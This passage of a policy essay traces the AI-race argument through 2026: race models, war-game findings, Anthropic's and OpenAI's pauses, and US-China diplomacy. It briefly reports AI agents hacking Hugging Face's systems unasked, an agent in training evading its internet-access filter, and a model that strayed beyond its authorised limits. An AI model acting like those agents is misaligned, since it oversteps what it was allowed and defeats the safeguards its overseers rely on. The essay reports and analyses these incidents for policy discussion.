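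| Teams | Enmity | If nobody knows any team's capability | If everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its own precautions. Otherwise the rival could overtake it by taking fewer. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

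That formula is consistent with both Aschenbrenner's claim and Futerman's, because a longer lead makes the leader more careful and greater hostility makes it less careful. If a campaign to double the lead also doubled the hostility, the leader would be no safer than before. The model also supports one part of Aschenbrenner's plan, since merging American companies into one project would reduce the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers too, but along with building trust between nations.

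The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and understands the danger equally well. Teams make one choice instead of reacting to events over several years. They cannot steal from one another, and no government regulates them. Precautions only slow a team down, whereas a real company that neglected them might lose customers or face lawsuits. Adding teams can even reduce the risk instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on precautions.

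### What happened in the war games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chose up to two policies of any kind and decided how to divide its AI research, and it could keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then worked out the results, often by rolling dice. Teams that reached the most advanced AI had to roll again to find out whether it was safe.

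In the games, the companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but they usually put most of their research into capability and rushed to add the missing safety work near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players came from backgrounds where such concerns were familiar.

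Players sometimes paused before anyone had built AGI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the games in which they did often went better. In a few games the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

Losing teams could also be dangerous, and in "quite a few games" the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader. Futerman had made the stronger claim that war seemed to be the default outcome of Intelligence Rising, but the facilitators gave no count. The facilitators became much more worried about war while running the games. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if China had agreed to respect the independence of Western states, partly because players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States.

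Games like these can suggest how a crisis might develop, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they wrote reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected and designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies did. Most of the players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, which makes their portrayal of Chinese leaders especially doubtful. Players also faced no real consequences for deploying an unsafe AI on the last turn.

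### New names for the safety institutes

Some decisions since 2025 show how governments and companies have treated safety while talking about a race. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its work on controlling AI continued under the new name, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

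The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test American models for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also look for back doors and covert influence in foreign AI, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek.

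Rivalry with China clearly affected the American centre's new tasks. But Lutnick's complaint about censorship came from domestic politics, and President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. China explains even less of the British decision. The British government wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services on the same day it renamed the institute. Futerman would expect a security label to push safety aside. In Britain the label narrowed the institute's focus but left room for alignment research, and in the United States it moved attention towards foreign threats.

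### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached certain levels of dangerous ability before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that promise in February 2026. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

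Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

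The difference between what Anthropic recommended for all developers and what it promised to do itself matters most for automated research, which might begin an intelligence explosion. Anthropic set its threshold at AI that could make two years of progress in one year, measured at the average speed of 2018 to 2024. It recommended that any developer at that point make a strong case that its models had no dangerous goals, that even governments could not steal them for catastrophic use, and that its employees could not misuse them. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security research, monitoring of its internal AI work, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the risks.

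Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its competitors. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also said it would try to follow its recommendations for the industry when it was confident that other relevant developers were doing so. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, with companies in place of countries. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

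In its own explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards on its own. Rivalry with China comes in indirectly, through what Anthropic described as a shift towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth".

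Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change, because a pause would have cost it revenue while its competitors kept selling. The collective-action argument may still be sound, but any company can use it, and if they all do, none will pause first. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

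### Companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI did slow down alone a few months later. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it said it had also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

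A longer interruption followed. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

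The threat of Chinese competition did not prevent any of this. But OpenAI had reasons other than caution to act. Its agents had attacked another company, and by 11 September a US senator had opened an investigation. It had just begun releasing a new flagship model, so stopping for a time would set it back less. OpenAI was also responding to things that had already gone wrong. A leader that uses its lead to slow down for safety, as Aschenbrenner imagined, would have to stop before a disaster, when it might have only a warning sign to justify the delay.

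In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

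Anthropic chose to pause alone nine months after saying that it could not promise to. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. The company could also afford the delay, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before announcing it. If the gap with China was still three to six months, a six-week pause would use up roughly a quarter to a half of it.

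Amodei did not accept that the pause meant giving up the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also acknowledged that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate.

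Both companies showed that a business can stop for weeks without an agreement or a law. Neither had to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion with a rival government close behind, which is the situation Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead for.

### Security against theft

People who want to race and people who want to slow down agree most easily on security. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the labs because a stolen model could erase the American lead. Futerman rejected almost everything else in Aschenbrenner's programme, but thought better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights were useful, and that governments and companies could pursue them through ordinary politics. A pause also does little good if someone can steal the model and carry on without its safeguards.

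Theft was one of the most common events in the game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described players who had worked carefully throughout a game and then found near the end that a rival had stolen their system. The researchers considered such thefts one of the most likely triggers of war late in an AI race.

Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations was "currently not possible", and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Aschenbrenner had argued for the same kind of help. UA.News reported that Anthropic had meanwhile started training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Isolation can also help contain an AI. OpenAI's September incident began when an agent got around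 a filter on its internet connection.

The two sides disagree about how much secrecy should come with security. In the race model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another's capabilities, which seems to favour secrecy. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and inspectors could not check compliance with a treaty without seeing some of what a company was doing. Anthropic suggested, as a partial answer, that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights and could defend only against outsiders. Until such a regime exists, an American company has to defend itself against China's best hackers whether it wants to win the race or to stop it.

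## What did governments and AI companies do with the argument from 2024 to 2026?

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. Instead, through the end of 2026, it helped private companies build AI faster, kept the best chips from China while offering it older ones, and in September 2026 agreed to talk to Beijing about the dangers of AI. Officials increasingly spoke of a race to superintelligence, but most of their policies would have suited a contest over any important technology.

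### What Washington was trying to win

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, four months after "Situational Awareness" and two weeks after Amodei proposed his entente. He told agencies to help keep the United States ahead in advanced AI, to use AI in defence and intelligence, and to work on international rules. The AI Safety Institute would test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the intelligence agencies would treat foreign spying on AI companies as a priority. The memorandum is about "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, but does not make AGI or superintelligence a goal.

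In October 2023, before the essays of 2024 were published, Biden ordered his staff to write the memorandum, so the essays weren't the reason he commissioned it. Some of his officials did expect something like AGI. Ben Buchanan, his adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extremely capable systems would probably arrive within a few years and that national security required the United States to keep leading. Aschenbrenner and Amodei believed much the same, but Buchanan may not have got the idea from them.

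In July 2025 Trump's White House published its own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan compared the contest to the space race and argued that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It proposed faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation, exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, and research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Its goals were technological dominance and market share. A country could achieve both without building superintelligence, and building it first would not guarantee market share.

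David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea of a sudden decisive lead. In August 2025 he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance. If he was right, the US had little need for a wartime programme and good reason to sell its AI as widely as possible.

The White House asked for public comments before writing the plan and received more than 10,000, which gave companies a well-documented way to influence it. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 repeated Altman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI, and asked for more infrastructure, lighter regulation and support for exporting American systems. The plan contains all of these, but many other companies wanted them too, so this doesn't show that officials were following OpenAI in particular.

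In November 2025, Trump came closer to the congressional commission's language when he ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The commission had cited the Manhattan Project as a model a year earlier. The department would combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

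The department said it aimed to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That is roughly the automation of science Karnofsky had in mind, but at a far slower pace. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, while Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year. Trump's order does not set a goal of acquiring AGI or cite the commission or Aschenbrenner. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was common by then, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been using it for months.

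The evidence of influence is better for JD Vance, the vice president, although it concerns a later text. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which rivalry with China pushes an American company to keep going with a dangerous system. Asked whether the United States might pause, Vance worried that China would not, and that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. *AI 2027* was meant as a warning about the race, but Vance still gave the race as his reason not to stop. Karnofsky had feared this kind of response in 2023.

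### Selling chips to a rival

US policy on chip exports changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies and partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and shut out China and Russia. Trump's Commerce Department cancelled it in May, days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was less powerful than Nvidia's best chips but much more powerful than the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market.

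Supporters of the sale argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that Huawei would use the money to catch up. This argument about market share makes sense if AI chips are like other products that lock customers in, but not if a lead of a few months will decide who controls the world. On Aschenbrenner's premises, each chip sold to China could run more automated researchers there. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the policy was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

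China bought fewer H200 chips than Nvidia had hoped. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought those companies were probably many years behind. The lack of orders weakens both sides of the argument, because the sales have so far done little to keep China dependent on American chips or to increase its computing power.

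Meanwhile the administration tried to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that from 19 November companies headquartered outside the United States needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Trump told Fox News in the same week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He seemed to want a general technological lead, with China a generation or so behind but still buying American chips.

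### The record of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts

| What Aschenbrenner forecast or called for | State of affairs by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government treats superintelligence as a matter of national security | Partly happened, mostly in what officials say |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, and no public sign of one |
| AI companies locked down against spies | Has not happened, though some companies have improved their security |
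| A firm coalition of allies that pools its resources | Has not happened, though some allies have agreed to cooperate on supplies |
| A settlement with China once America is clearly winning | Not yet due, but talks have begun without a victory |

The government project could still appear on time, but the United States has not been moving toward it. At the end of 2026 the leading companies were still separate competitors raising their own money, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

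The forecast about security has been less accurate. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was still asking the government to require strong protection for model weights, regular tests of whether companies' systems can be broken into, and cooperation against the most capable foreign hackers. The Action Plan had also encouraged American companies to release open models, so that the rest of the world would build on them. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which suggests that the government did not see weights as the key to military supremacy.

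The nearest thing to a coalition is Pax Silica, a set of agreements on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy that the State Department began in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. It is directly connected to the argument of 2024 through Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had said that China was racing towards AGI, and who led the initiative as an under secretary of state. But the partners did not pool computing power or agree to build AI together, as Aschenbrenner's version of the Quebec Agreement would require. Eleven months after Pax Silica began, the United States was demanding licences for chips bound for Singapore.

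Amodei's essays also suggest that no such coalition existed. He called for an entente of democracies in October 2024, and in June 2026 he was still writing that democracies should seek to form one.

### Amodei's second thoughts

Amodei publicly revised his version of the argument several times, though at first it changed little. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at a lower cost in January 2025, he wrote that export controls were even more "existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. The following month, Anthropic complained that an international summit in Paris had given too little attention to AI's risks and to the need for democracies to keep the lead.

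He also explained how he hoped to combine speed with safety in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone, but he hoped that export controls could create a lead. If America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making sure its AI was safe, though he warned that the plan "may be futile". Aschenbrenner had proposed the same plan with the same numbers.

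In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. It could take ten mental steps for every one that anybody else took. He then asked what a national security adviser should fear:

- The new country might have hostile aims of its own.
- Terrorists might use its people to cause destruction.
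- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- The speed of change might be destabilising in ways that nobody foresaw.

In the entente passage of 2024, Amodei described powerful AI as a tool for a coalition. Here he wrote that it could also be an enemy, and he treated a hostile China as one danger among several. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarised his advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

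The EA Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* pointed out the tension in this position. Amodei described billions of autonomous drones and a global dictatorship that could see everything anyone did. He was alarmed that China might get there first because it was an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, which was part of why he thought his company must help the United States. As with Aschenbrenner's argument, much depends on whether American institutions could resist the temptation to use AI in the same way.

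Amodei tried to answer that worry in his June essay. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and to make such weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, instead of having them blindly follow orders. He also wanted independent testers to check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

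But the June essay also contains his strongest claim about the military value of a lead. He wrote that a nation three years behind, facing one with powerful AI, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. More than four centuries separate those two armies, so the leader would have to make progress at around 150 times the normal speed to open such a gap in three years. Aschenbrenner assumed a tenfold speed-up. Amodei gave no estimate of his own, and few people thought China was three years behind.

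Amodei's coalition had become easier to join. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and countries that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards, including not using AI for repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. This is closer to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* than to the "eternal 1991" of 2024, though Amodei still wanted democracies to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the coalition as a bloc of like-minded democracies walling itself off from autocracies.

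### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

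He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought spending one or two extra years on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

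This only partly reversed Amodei's position. He had already wanted to use part of a lead for safety work, and he still promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But he now wanted to slow down at once, whereas in 2025 he had talked of building a margin first. He also wrote that his steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China could begin before the democracies had won anything. In 2024 he had expected the democracies' adversaries to accept a deal only once they were isolated.

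The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of them is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. The columnist objected that those talks had limited missiles, which satellites can count, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because they could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance.

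The columnist also applied a model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the two sides can end up in one of four situations, depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and how likely the prize is to exist: both pause, both race, they face a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The columnist thought Amodei was assuming the last of these and trying to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing would do more good than another chip rule, and Amodei wrote one sentence about sharing such evidence.

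Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thought Amodei had asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked which abilities China would lead in, how a small advantage in a model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Ding and Dafoe's research on electricity raises the same questions. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard also doubted that the United States could control an AI that powerful.

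In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate with people who called it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". He suggested talking about what both countries could lose. Governments have negotiated with enemies they described in worse terms, so harsh language does not make an agreement impossible. But it makes the proposal easier for Chinese opponents of an agreement to dismiss, and some of them did.

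Chinese state media treated Amodei's essay as another attempt to contain China. The Global Times called it a way to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay.

American critics were more interested in Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. He agreed that competition was dangerous and was willing to assume Amodei was sincere, but did not think the industry should police itself.

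Amodei asked for binding laws in the second part of the essay, published on 30 November. Its most specific proposal is a legally required waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait itself, and he wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. He compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in the same essay he estimated American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead he wanted to protect. In 2025 he had imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead for safety. A quarter of six to twelve months is only six weeks to three months, about as long as Anthropic's delay to its next model or the waiting period he wanted in law. The waiting period would apply to each new model, though it would delay progress by less than its full length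 because human researchers and older models could carry on working. Unless China adopted something similar, waiting periods over a few generations of models could still use up most of the lead.

Freedom Bunker also reported an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who could stop it. Amodei discussed limits on government power in June, but he had not explained how to stop officials from using a speed limit to favour one company over another.

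### Trump's refusal and the accord

Others in the industry agreed with Amodei. Employees of AI companies had published a letter in July, and Alberto thought the September resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had made worries about safety mainstream. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days.

Trump refused to slow AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said the United States must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. These remarks are very close to Aschenbrenner's premise, but there is no public evidence that either man took the idea from him, and it is older than his essays. Altman had made much the same point in 2024 by quoting Putin.

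Trump also adopted the word, and his administration began to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Because the term covered ordinary chatbots as well as AI that far exceeds people, a promise to lead the world in SI might mean a race to build a machine that could overpower every army, or just more sales of current products. Trump's other policies fit the goal of increasing sales better.

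On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it as similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. The signatories did not agree to limit how fast they improved their models. The accord left private companies in charge of building AI, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

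Some members of Congress accepted that superintelligence was possible but drew the opposite conclusion from Trump's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause after Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November about losing control of superintelligence. Wang had already taken part in the debate about deterrence as a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

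### Talking to Beijing

Four days before the accord, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

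Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, and would try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is much less than a treaty, since neither country has to limit anything. Neither could therefore gain by cheating, so Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout does not apply. A warning channel could still prevent the mistaken attacks that critics of deterrence by sabotage feared.

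Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

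In November 2024 Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that in writing. The 2026 understanding covers far more kinds of decision but rests on one official's account of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how it would work.

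Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He said America "must stay ahead", but that this had nothing to do with keeping people in charge of military operations, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He was right that rivals can agree on particular dangers while competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. An agreement that reduced one side's lead would be a harder test, and neither government offered one. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would put up some "joint guardrails", then reminded them that "whoever wins SI wins".

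Beijing threatened countermeasures in response to the American chip rule announced three days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough. Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements, but the Reuters report of his remarks mentions no formal session of the dialogue due by November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
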